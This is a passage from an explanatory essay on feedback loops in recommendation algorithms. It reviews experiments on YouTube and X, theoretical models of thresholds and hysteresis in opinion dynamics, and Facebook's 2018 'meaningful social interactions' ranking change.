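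For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one always followed the top recommendation in the sidebar, another followed a random one from the sidebar, and the third followed a random one from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person did, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. There was no sign that following recommendations led to steadily more extreme videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences. But the real person's history already includes videos that YouTube recommended, which may have shaped those preferences. The experiment shows what happens after a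 viewer starts following only recommendations, but not how the viewer's preferences formed.

A second experiment measured forgetting time, the number of videos it takes for recommendations to stop reflecting an old taste. Each bot watched 30 or 120 videos from the history of one of 44 far-right viewers, then switched to the history of someone who watched centrist content. Within about 30 videos, the bots' sidebar recommendations looked like those of a viewer with no far-right history, regardless of how long the earlier history was. Homepage recommendations also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but they still included a few far-right videos after 90, and they took longer to adjust for bots with the longer history.

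A short forgetting time damps the feedback loop, because an interest that someone has lost soon disappears from their recommendations. It doesn't help if the person's taste has really changed, since they will keep choosing the same kind of video and the system will keep recommending it. The results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm and claimed to have cut viewing of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the forgetting time might be different at normal speed.

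With real viewers, a change in recommendations can last longer. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, recruited 2,142 frequent users to install a browser extension for a month. After a week of recording, the extension played videos from balanced news channels in a hidden tab for some of these users for two weeks, so that YouTube would treat them as news viewers. YouTube recommended more news to them, and they watched more of it. Both increases persisted after the extension stopped playing the videos. A banner reminding another group of the benefits of news had no observable effect on what they watched.

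Yu and colleagues found that recommendations influenced viewing more strongly than viewing influenced later recommendations. This is unusually direct evidence of a loop on a real platform, because the study measured both effects in the same people. The loop changed what people watched for at least a short time, but the extra news apparently did not affect their political participation, affective polarization, the accuracy of their beliefs or their support for democratic norms.

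### Half an hour of slanted videos

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested the effect on opinions more directly. They built a website that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

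Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again right after it. Liu and colleagues averaged the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They had enough participants to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, but almost all the estimated effects of slanted recommendations were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 points more conservative.

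The slanted version only slightly changed which videos people watched. Because each set of recommendations depends on the latest video, someone who picks at random has a 75% chance of choosing a video from the first video's side at the first choice, then 62.5%, 56% and 53%. That averages about 62%, compared with 50% in the balanced version, a difference of half a video out of four. The measured differences were 12 percentage points for conservatives and 6 for liberals, so people watched only about a half or a quarter of an extra video from their own side, which few would expect to polarize anyone.

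The fourth experiment avoided this problem by giving 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Some sequences became more extreme and others stayed equally extreme throughout. Increasing extremity had no detectable effect. Moderates did move towards the side of the videos they were assigned, so the videos could persuade people and the survey could detect it.

Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They note that 23 minutes is long for an experiment of this kind, since the median in comparable studies from one journal over a decade was 101 seconds. But 23 minutes is very short compared with the processes in the models. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, showing a user one of the fastest-growing items five times would typically raise the probability of a click only from 73%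 to about 73.5%, although the user's interest in that item eventually grows without limit.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment was also limited because it only took the ranked feed away. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare such designs to testing the language app Duolingo by asking long-time learners to stop for a week. Their fluency would hardly change, but that wouldn't mean they had learned nothing from the app.

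In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. "Following" showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. "For you" used an algorithm that reordered these posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. The researchers explain in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that earlier studies had switched the algorithm off for people who might have used it for years, but nobody had tested the effect of switching it on.

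The polling company YouGov recruited active X users in the United States. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to keep using it and complete a second survey. The experiment lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second, and 85% of these said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

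The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Those for opinions are positive if people became more conservative.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| All opinions on policy and current events | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| View that investigations of Trump are unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
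| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the difference, and Democrats' views hardly changed.

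The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks, but that can't be the whole reason, because a different change to X's feed affected polarization in ten days. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024). Their treatment targeted hostility between the parties, whereas switching between X's two feeds changed many things at once.

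To find out what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues paid some participants to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had a larger share of posts by political activists (27.3% compared with 21.5%) and a smaller share from news organizations (11.3% compared with 26.7%).

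The researchers' explanation for the asymmetry is that the algorithm changes whom people follow:

1. The algorithm shows a user posts by activists whom the user doesn't follow.
2. The user likes some of these posts and follows the activists.
3. The user later switches to the chronological feed, which shows posts from every followed account.
4. The activists' posts keep arriving, although the algorithm no longer selects them.

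The data support the second step. Among people who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account after the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their "Following" tabs was also 9 percentage points higher than in the tabs of those who stayed. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

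This explanation may cover only part of the effect. Among those who had used the algorithm from the start, only about 10% followed a conservative account. The classification probably misses some accounts, but if the figure is roughly right, most of these users followed no account that could keep sending them conservative posts. Their opinions may have persisted simply because people who have changed their minds don't need constant reminders to stay convinced.

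### Whether the effect on X is hysteresis

Gauthier and colleagues' results look like hysteresis, because opinions stayed where they were after people switched the algorithm off. But a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another don't by themselves show that the two effects differ. If switching the algorithm off exactly undid the effect of switching it on, the two effects would add up to zero. The standard error of their sum is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which can be worked out from the published *p*-values:

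| | Sum of the two effects | Standard error of the sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.140 − 0.055 = 0.085 | √(0.057² + 0.032²) ≈ 0.065 | 1.3 |
| Opinions | 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141 | √(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049 | 2.9 |

For engagement, only one of the two effects is significant, but their sum is 1.3 standard errors from zero, which could easily arise by chance, so switching the algorithm off may have undone the whole effect of switching it on. For opinions, chance would produce a sum as far from zero as the observed one only about four times in a thousand, so the asymmetry is probably real. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of switching off on opinions runs from about −0.03 to 0.06, so seven weeks without the algorithm probably undid no more than about a quarter of a 0.12 shift.

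The levels of opinion in the four groups also fit hysteresis:

| Share of participants who | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Have a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

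The three groups that had recently used the algorithm resemble one another and differ from the group that had not. A lasting effect of exposure would produce this pattern.

However, the first two groups, unlike the last two, had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment. Random assignment makes the groups within each pair comparable, but not the two pairs. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older on average, more likely to have a degree, and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each pair to match the other on such characteristics and found the same asymmetry. They acknowledge that reweighting doesn't correct for differences they didn't measure. For example, people who turn off an algorithm may care more about controlling what they read, and may react differently when they lose that control.

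Another possible explanation involves no lasting effect. The algorithm could move people's opinions when it is new to them, with the effect wearing off within a year even if they keep using it. Switching it on would then change opinions in the first seven weeks, but switching it off for long-time users would not, because there would be no effect left to undo. The similar levels in the last three columns count against this explanation, but only if the people who chose different feeds would otherwise have held similar opinions.

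The users' earlier history also gives reason to doubt that the algorithm's effects are permanent. Twitter introduced its feed algorithm in 2016, and by 2023 people had to opt out of it, so many of those on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithm before. If its effects were permanent, these users would already have shown them when the experiment began, and switching the algorithm back on should have changed little. It did change their opinions, so either the earlier effects had faded or the 2023 algorithm pushed opinions in a way that earlier versions had not.

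A better test would switch the algorithm on for a random group of people who use the chronological feed, switch it off after seven weeks, and survey them for a year. For half of the group, researchers could also restore the original list of followed accounts. If opinions returned to normal only in that half, the change in followed accounts would be the cause. If opinions returned slowly in both halves, the effect would be a long delay rather than hysteresis. Until someone runs this test, the X experiment is good evidence that seven weeks of a ranked feed can shift some opinions, and suggestive evidence that the shift lasts.

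Even if this is hysteresis, it probably comes from the list of followed accounts, which persists until someone edits it and can grow one account at a time without any threshold. Retraining doesn't change that list. YouTube's sidebar gave so much weight to recent viewing that the influence of a far-right history could disappear within 30 videos, whereas a chronological feed keeps showing posts from every account the user follows, however long ago they followed it. As in the sleep-reminder experiment, a temporary change to the ranking may have had an effect that outlasted it, but through the user's own settings instead of the system's estimates.

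### What a few weeks with individuals can miss

The most obvious gap in these experiments is slow effects. A null result after a few weeks rules out fast change but provides little evidence about gradual drift. Suppose a feed moves its users' opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a month. Over seven weeks, the change would be less than 0.02, too small for even the larger part of the X experiment to distinguish from zero. At the same rate, it would reach 0.6 after five years, about five times the effect of switching X's algorithm on.

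Small effects can matter in politics too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people left Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election. The estimated effect was a 2.6% shift in votes, enough to decide a close election, but it was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. An experiment can thus be too small to detect an effect that would matter across a whole country.

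Users also affect one another, which complicates these experiments. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends discovered through the algorithm and shared. In the Meta experiments, nearly everyone outside the small treatment group kept the ordinary feed, so a treated user's feed still depended on what the algorithm had shown to others. This makes the two groups more alike and shrinks the measured effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that avoiding the problem would require assigning whole networks of friends and family to the same feed, and they know of no social media experiment that has done so.

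An experiment that compares two groups of users on the same platform can entirely miss a ranking's effect on what creators write, because both groups read posts by the same creators. If a ranking rewards angry posts, politicians may learn to write more of them, and users in both groups will then read angrier posts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study that found a 23% rise in incivility among US politicians on Twitter and attributed part of it to the positive feedback that their uncivil tweets received.

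Simulations can estimate what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. They measured segregation, which is high when politicians and outlets share many followers within their own cluster and few with other clusters. When they simulated a chronological feed for all users, segregation fell in every month, individual users spread their retweets over more sources, and engagement fell slightly.

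The Meta experiment could not have detected such a change, because segregation is a property of the whole network. But the model reproduces the real changes in segregation only moderately well (a correlation of 0.61), and it overestimates the level. It also takes the politicians' and outlets' posts as given, so it leaves out any change in what they choose to write. The model doesn't cover opinions either, so a less segregated simulated network is compatible with the finding that a chronological feed doesn't change users' attitudes.

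Bak-Coleman and colleagues use a power grid to explain why tests on individuals may also miss sudden change. Suppose engineers test whether high demand causes blackouts by raising demand at randomly chosen substations. If they choose only a few, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If they choose enough, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. In both cases the treated and untreated substations end up in the same state, so comparing them shows no effect of demand. Experiments on a small fraction of users could likewise all find little or no effect whether or not social media has such a breaking point, though the analogy doesn't show that it has one.

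## Thresholds at which a loop changes its behaviour

Experiments on a small share of users could miss a threshold, so most of the case for one comes from theory. Two of the models described earlier have thresholds. In the urn model, one item comes to dominate if the exponent *a* is above 1, and in the linear interest model, interest diverges if *k* is above 0. Other researchers have derived thresholds for a whole retraining process or population, and each result depends on particular assumptions about how people respond.

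### When repeated retraining settles

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that tells everyone leaving a concert to take the same side road, which then fills up. A recommender's predictions are performative because a video with a high predicted score gets more exposure.

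Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, ask whether a company that keeps retraining on the resulting data ever reaches a model that further retraining would leave unchanged. They prove that it does, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If changing the model by one unit never moves the data points by more than half a unit on average, ε is 0.5.
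- γ measures how sharply the training error rises as the model moves away from its best fit. When γ is high, the data pin the model down firmly.
- β limits how quickly the slope of that error can change when the model or the data change. When β is low, a shift in the data has little pull on the model.

Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so εβ/γ is an upper bound on the loop gain.

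In the paper's simplest example, γ equals β and the condition is just ε < 1. Suppose a system predicts how many thousand views a video will get next week. The video gets 1,000 views from outside links, plus ε views for every view predicted, because a higher prediction brings more exposure. If the company retrains every week on the previous week's views,

next prediction = 1 + ε × current prediction

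This is the loop-gain sum again, with ε as the gain, and the prediction settles at 1/(1 − ε):

| ε | Prediction settles at | Retrainings needed to close 99% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 views | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 views | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100,000 views | 459 |
| 1 or more | Grows without limit | – |

The loop enters a different regime when ε crosses 1, but without a sudden jump. At ε = 0.99, weekly retraining would take almost nine years to close the gap. For the first few months, the growth would look much the same as at ε = 1.01.

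When the condition holds, there is only one stable model, which rules out hysteresis. If a company changed its ranking for a month and then changed it back, the system would eventually return to its earlier state. But Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that in the basic framework, people respond to each model as if it were the first one deployed. The lasting shift in opinions after people switched off X's algorithm suggests that earlier models may still affect real users, and the theorem can't represent such effects.

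Retraining can also oscillate indefinitely instead of diverging. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained prediction alternates between 1 and 0. No value of ε describes this response, because a tiny change in the model can flip every outcome. A recommender's ranking cut-off is similarly abrupt. The response is probably much smoother across millions of users with different cut-offs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

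A loop that breaks the condition may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove only that retraining can fail at any ε above the limit. They also simulated a lender whose applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. When the lender updated its model in small steps, the model settled for the weaker applicant responses tested, even though every response tested was stronger than the proven limit for that method.

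The limit is also looser when some of the data don't depend on the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) measures this independence with a number α, and the upper bound on the gain becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ. With γ equal to β and ε = 1.5, retraining is sure to settle if α stays above one third. People who find videos through search or friends could therefore keep a loop below its threshold, much as exploration does in the urn model.

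A loop can settle on a model that doesn't have the smallest possible error. Suppose football fans would click on a match video 60% of the time and everyone else 40%, and each percentage point by which the system's prediction differs from 50% moves the real click rate 0.3 points in the same direction. Retraining then settles at 64% and 36%, according to a formula from Perdomo and colleagues. Predicting 75% and 25% would give the smallest average error, with real rates of 67.5% and 32.5%. These predictions exaggerate the difference between the groups, but they also widen the real difference, which makes people easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some cases the only stable model is the worst possible one by the company's own measure of error.

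### Personalized feeds and the size of a group

De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2022), in *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*, study a population in which everyone holds one of two opinions. The model repeats three steps:

1. Pick a person at random.
2. With probability λ, give them the opinion that their personalized feed shows. Otherwise, have them copy another person picked at random.
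3. Adjust their feed slightly in favour of the opinion they now hold.

Each adjustment multiplies the odds that the feed will show the user's current opinion by 1 + δ. At δ = 0.01, if a user has held opinion A at 100 more updates than opinion B, the feed shows them A about 73% of the time.

Without the feeds, random copying always brings the whole group to one opinion in the end. With them, the outcome depends on which of two changes becomes strong first. By chance, the group leans slightly to one side, and the feeds amplify this lean. Meanwhile, individual histories drift apart, so some people's feeds come to favour A and others' B. If the common lean becomes strong first, all the feeds favour the same opinion and the group reaches consensus. If individual differences grow first, the group can stay divided.

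The size of the group matters because chance leans average out in a large group, so the common lean starts smaller and takes longer to grow. Individual histories drift apart at the same speed however many people there are. Measured in updates per person, the two processes take about

common lean: (1/δ) × ln(N/2δ)
individual differences: (1/λδ) × ln(1 + λ/δ)

The two times are equal when the number of people is

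N* = 2δ(1 + λ/δ)^(1/λ)

The table gives this size for δ = 0.01, along with two other results from the same paper:

| λ | N* | Consensus still assured up to about | Critical size if feeds learn almost at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 519 million | 10.5 billion | 810,000 |
| 0.2 | 82,000 | 327,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 | 1,900 | 2,550 | 670 |

Groups smaller than about N* always reach consensus, but this crossover size is below the true critical size. Just above N*, some people's feeds have already turned towards the minority opinion, but the majority can still win those people back. A second formula guarantees consensus up to the sizes in the third column, and the true critical size is higher still. Above the critical size, groups can stay polarized. Chance also blurs the boundary, so when De Marzo and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each setting, the share of runs that ended in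 consensus fell gradually as the groups grew.

Doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the critical size N* more than 6,000 times smaller. With slow-learning feeds, a million people would agree at λ = 0.1 but probably stay divided at λ = 0.3.

Whether a division lasts depends on how lopsided it is. If someone's feed shows only the minority opinion, it pulls them towards that opinion with strength λ, while the rest of the group pulls them towards the majority opinion with strength (1 − λ)m, where *m* is the difference between the two camps' shares. The feed's pull is stronger if m is less than λ/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.3, a division can therefore last if the larger camp has less than about 71% of the people. At λ = 0.1 the limit is about 56%, and at λ = 0.5 or above a division can last however large the majority is.

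This condition implies hysteresis. Suppose a million people have split 52 to 48 at λ = 0.3, and the platform then lowers λ to 0.1. A group starting at that value would reach consensus, but this one stays divided because its majority is below 56%. Raising λ would not divide a group that had long agreed, since every feed would repeat the shared opinion. The threshold therefore matters most when a new question comes up.

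*Filter Bubble effect in the multistate voter model* (Iannelli, De Marzo and Castellano, 2022) studies a model with any number of possible opinions. In simulations with 10,000 people and 10,000 possible opinions, the group always reached consensus when the strength of personalization, λ, was 0.04, sometimes did at 0.05 and never did at 0.08. The threshold became sharper in larger groups, but the change across it looks continuous, because only a small fraction of the opinions survive just above it. The threshold also falls towards zero as the group grows, so in a large enough group even very weak personalization prevents consensus.

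These results are a poor guide to real politics. Both models assume that everyone would eventually agree without feeds, but real populations disagree about most political questions with or without them. Both also assume that anyone is equally likely to influence anyone else. The effect of group size depends on the common lean arising purely by chance. A news event that tilted everyone slightly the same way would make consensus more likely in a group of any size. The simulated feeds also keep a permanent record of users' tastes, while YouTube's sidebar could stop reflecting an old taste within about 30 videos.

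### A stronger push that moves people less

In the voter models, the boundary is blurred or the change across it is continuous. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, find a threshold with a real jump. Opinions in their model run from −1 to 1, and someone trying to move everyone towards 1 sends the whole population the same recommendation, *u*, again and again. A person with opinion *x* responds by the rule

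next opinion = a × neighbours' average + (1 − a) × u × e^(−α(u − x)²)

The last factor is 1 when the recommendation matches the person's opinion and shrinks towards 0 as the two move apart, so people discount views far from their own. The parameter α sets how quickly they do so. The table shows where the paper's equation takes a group that starts out neutral, at 0, when α is 4:

| Recommendation | Where the group settles |
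|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 |

The threshold is 0.7835. Below it, a group that shares one opinion has a single resting point, the recommendation itself. At the threshold a second resting point appears, and just above the threshold it splits into a stable point and an unstable one (a fold bifurcation). Where the group ends up then depends on which side of the unstable point it starts. When the recommendation is 0.90, the unstable point is at about 0.55, so a group that starts above 0.55 moves up to 0.90 and one that starts below it moves down to 0.05.

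Grünter and colleagues describe this as bistability, meaning that two stable outcomes are possible under the same conditions. It leads to hysteresis, where the same recommendation can have a different result depending on what came before it. Suppose a recommendation of 0.90 has left the group at 0.05, and the sender gradually lowers it. The group rises slowly to about 0.22, then jumps to 0.78 when the recommendation falls below 0.7835. If the sender then raises the recommendation again in small steps, the group follows it up to 0.90 instead of returning to 0.05.

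The jump depends heavily on how the formula treats people who are far from the recommendation. Their recommendation term falls to 0, which pulls them towards neutral and creates the lower resting point. Someone who ignored a distant recommendation would presumably keep their current opinion instead. If people moved a fraction of the way towards the recommendation, with the same discount for distance, the only resting point would be the recommendation itself. A neutral group would move very slowly at first but eventually reach 0.90.

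The result also applies only to one fixed message sent to everyone, with no retraining, so it isn't a feedback loop in the usual sense. When Grünter and colleagues let the system tailor its recommendations, the threshold disappeared. The best policy is always to recommend something somewhat beyond the person's current opinion, such as 0.35 to someone at 0 and 0.68 to someone at 0.5. This moves people to 1 from any starting point. In this model, personalization makes the change gradual instead of sudden and shifts opinions further.

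### How heavily a platform can weight engagement

The threshold in Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, lies in the platform's own objective. They imagine a system that plans its recommendations over unlimited time to minimize a total cost. For one user and one topic, the main part of the cost at each moment is

P × x² + E × u² − W × x × u

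Here *x* is the user's opinion, with 0 as neutral, and *u* is the slant of the recommendation. *P* penalizes extreme opinions, *E* penalizes strong recommendations ("effort" in the paper's terms), and *W* rewards engagement, which in the model is high when the recommendation matches the user's opinion. The full objective function also penalizes moving users away from the opinions they would hold without recommendations, mismatch between recommendation and opinion, and showing connected users different recommendations.

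Mariano and Frasca prove a condition under which the cost is always positive, so that the usual theory guarantees a stable result. With P and E both equal to 1 and no penalty for moving users away from their baseline opinions, the guarantee holds only if W is below 2. This limit is easiest to see when the system recommends exactly what the user already thinks (u = x). The cost is then (2 − W)x², so more extreme opinions raise the platform's cost if W is below 2 and lower it if W is above 2. The mismatch penalty doesn't change this limit, because it is zero when u = x.

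Above 2, instability is possible but not certain, because users may resist. Suppose a user's inner belief is neutral and pulls on their opinion as strongly as the recommendation does. Their opinion then settles halfway between the two, so holding it at x takes a recommendation of 2x. The cost becomes

x² + (2x)² − W × x × 2x = (5 − 2W)x²

which is negative only if W is above 2.5. At W = 2.2 the guarantee has gone, but the best policy still lets this user's opinion return to neutral.

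The outcome jumps when the weight W crosses 2.5. The paper's model doesn't limit how extreme recommendations can be, so there would be no limit to how far the opinion could move. In a more realistic version, where the most extreme content available is at 1, the best long-run policy at W = 2.4 leaves the user at 0. Raising W by about 8%, to 2.6, changes the best policy to one that shows only the most extreme content and holds the user at 0.5.

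A heavy penalty on extreme opinions doesn't necessarily prevent instability. Without a mismatch penalty, the limit on W is 2√(P × E), so it rises to 6 if P is 9 and E is 1. At that limit the cost is (u − 3x)², which the platform can keep at zero by always recommending something three times as extreme as the user's current opinion. The user's opinion then grows exponentially. This example simplifies one of Mariano and Frasca's. In another of their examples, policies can get arbitrarily close to a lower bound on the cost, but none can reach it.

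Most recommenders predict responses to the next few items rather than planning in this way. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the use of reinforcement learning to plan further ahead as largely experimental. Mariano and Frasca also assume that the system knows every user's opinion and who influences whom. The threshold is therefore more relevant to setting the weights in a system that does plan ahead than to the feeds people use now.

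### Measuring the thresholds

London's Millennium Bridge is a physical example of a threshold that engineers measured. The footbridge opened in June 2000, swayed sideways under the crowd, and closed two days later. People on a moving deck adjust their steps to keep their balance, which pushes the deck further, so each walker cancels a little of the bridge's damping. When engineers later tested the bridge with more and more walkers, the sway stayed small up to a critical number and then grew rapidly. They solved the problem by adding dampers. A recommender is similar in that people respond to it in ways that push it further, and a steady increase in one quantity can raise the loop gain above 1 with little warning. But the sway dies away once the crowd leaves, whereas a changed opinion or a longer list of followed accounts can remain. The walkers also all feel the same deck, so their pushes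 add up, while personalized feeds can move people in opposite directions. Finally, the engineers could close the bridge, count the walkers and repeat the test, which is harder to do with a recommender in use.

The thresholds for recommenders remain theoretical. None of Perdomo and colleagues, De Marzo and colleagues, Grünter and colleagues, or Mariano and Frasca report measuring their parameters on a real platform. Mariano and Frasca write that the social network, the links between topics and the strength of people's inner beliefs should be estimated from data. De Marzo and colleagues suggest studying communities that have to choose between two options, to look for a maximum community size or a maximum majority in a lasting division.

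*Performative Power* (2022) comes closer to a measurement, using Narayanan and Kalyanam's earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised clicks per showing by 0.0048 from a base of about 0.023, an increase of 21%. This is the effect of exposure on behaviour, which is only one part of the loop. To calculate the gain, researchers would also need to know how much the extra clicks raise the advertisement's next score, and how much the higher score improves its position. The YouTube experiment that played news videos in a hidden tab measured effects in both directions, but only for one kind of content over a few weeks.

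A platform could measure the gain by giving a random set of videos extra exposure, retraining the system, and recording how much extra exposure they get in the next round. It would need to try pushes of several sizes, because small ones can miss a threshold. In the model by Grünter and colleagues, with *a* at 0.5, any small disturbance to a group resting at the recommended opinion halves at each step, whether the recommendation is 0.40 or 0.90, so the measured gain would be 0.5 in both cases. At 0.40 the group would also recover from a large disturbance, but at 0.90 a push that took it below 0.55 would leave it near neutral.

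## Gradual and sudden change on real platforms

If a feedback loop on a real platform crossed a threshold, the platform's history should show a sudden change that nothing else explains well. Sudden changes are common, but most have simpler explanations. When a company alters its ranking rule, many accounts see an abrupt change at about the same time. A single viral post rises steeply and then fades. An influx of new users can change what does well on a platform even if the ranking stays the same.

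One person's feed can also change abruptly as the system infers what they like. Suppose 5% of people are drawn to sad videos and are three times as likely as everyone else to watch one to the end. Each sad video that a new TikTok user finishes triples the odds that they belong to this group, so the probability rises from 5% to 14% after one video, then to 32%, 59%, 81% and 93%. A feed that followed this estimate could fill with sad videos in a single sitting, even if the user's tastes and the ranking rule stayed the same. The steep rise in the middle comes from learning about a new user, so it would occur even if the company never retrained the model.

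The table sorts the main sudden changes on Facebook and X by their likeliest cause.

| Date | Sudden change | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | Engagement with news on Facebook stops falling and starts to rise | New ranking rule |
| Late 2018 | Local Republican parties overtake local Democratic parties on Facebook | Unclear |
| Early 2020 | Engagement with news on Facebook drops, and clicks on far-right sites rise | New ranking rule, the pandemic or both |
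| 2022 and 2023 | Reactions to news on Facebook fall in two large steps | Company cuts to news |
| Late 2022 | Contentious accounts on Twitter get more engagement | New users |
| February 2023 | Elon Musk's posts get far more views for four days | Company boost |
| July 2024 | Views of Musk's posts more than double | Political news, a company boost or both |

None of the research on these changes shows a feedback loop crossing a threshold. The jump in late 2018 is the closest case, and it followed the best-documented ranking change.

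### The new weights of 2018

Before that change, activity on Facebook was slowly declining. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer personal posts for years. Facebook's teams never fully explained the decline, but they concluded that the amount of video and other professional content probably contributed. A feedback loop could have caused this drift, because people who watch more videos are shown more videos, which leave less room for posts from friends, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

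In January 2018, Facebook began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", a score that gives points for each kind of response. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, lists the values at launch, which included:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji such as "angry", or reshare without text | 5 |
| Comment, message or reshare of some substance (roughly five different words or more) | 30 |

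Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. It settled on the values in just over a month, with the help of a survey of over 69,000 people in five countries.

Suppose a post about a new library gets 100 likes, while a post attacking a politician gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and five long comments. Ignoring the closeness factors, the library post scores 100 and the attack scores 20 + 50 + 150 = 220, although about a third as many people responded to the attack.

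Facebook later cut the value of an angry reaction to 1.5 points and planned to reduce it to zero from around October 2020. With the other values unchanged, the attack's score would fall to 185 and then to 170. It would still easily beat the library post, because an angry reader who comments earns it 30 points. The formula had also boosted posts that were likely to collect comments and reshares further down a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020.

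### How publishers and parties adapted

The ranking changed within weeks, but the posts available to rank kept changing for a year or more. In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while posts about self-care and animals had trouble getting noticed. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One successful BuzzFeed post, a list of things white people supposedly say, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with one another.

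That November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments below them were more negative. According to Metz, the researcher then checked 13 other popular publishers and websites and found that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed. By April 2019, Facebook's researchers had collected complaints from political parties in several European countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

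This is the feedback loop that runs through creators. The parties probably responded gradually to the company's sudden change. If the negative share of the Polish party's posts rose at a steady pace between the launch and the report, it rose by two percentage points a month.

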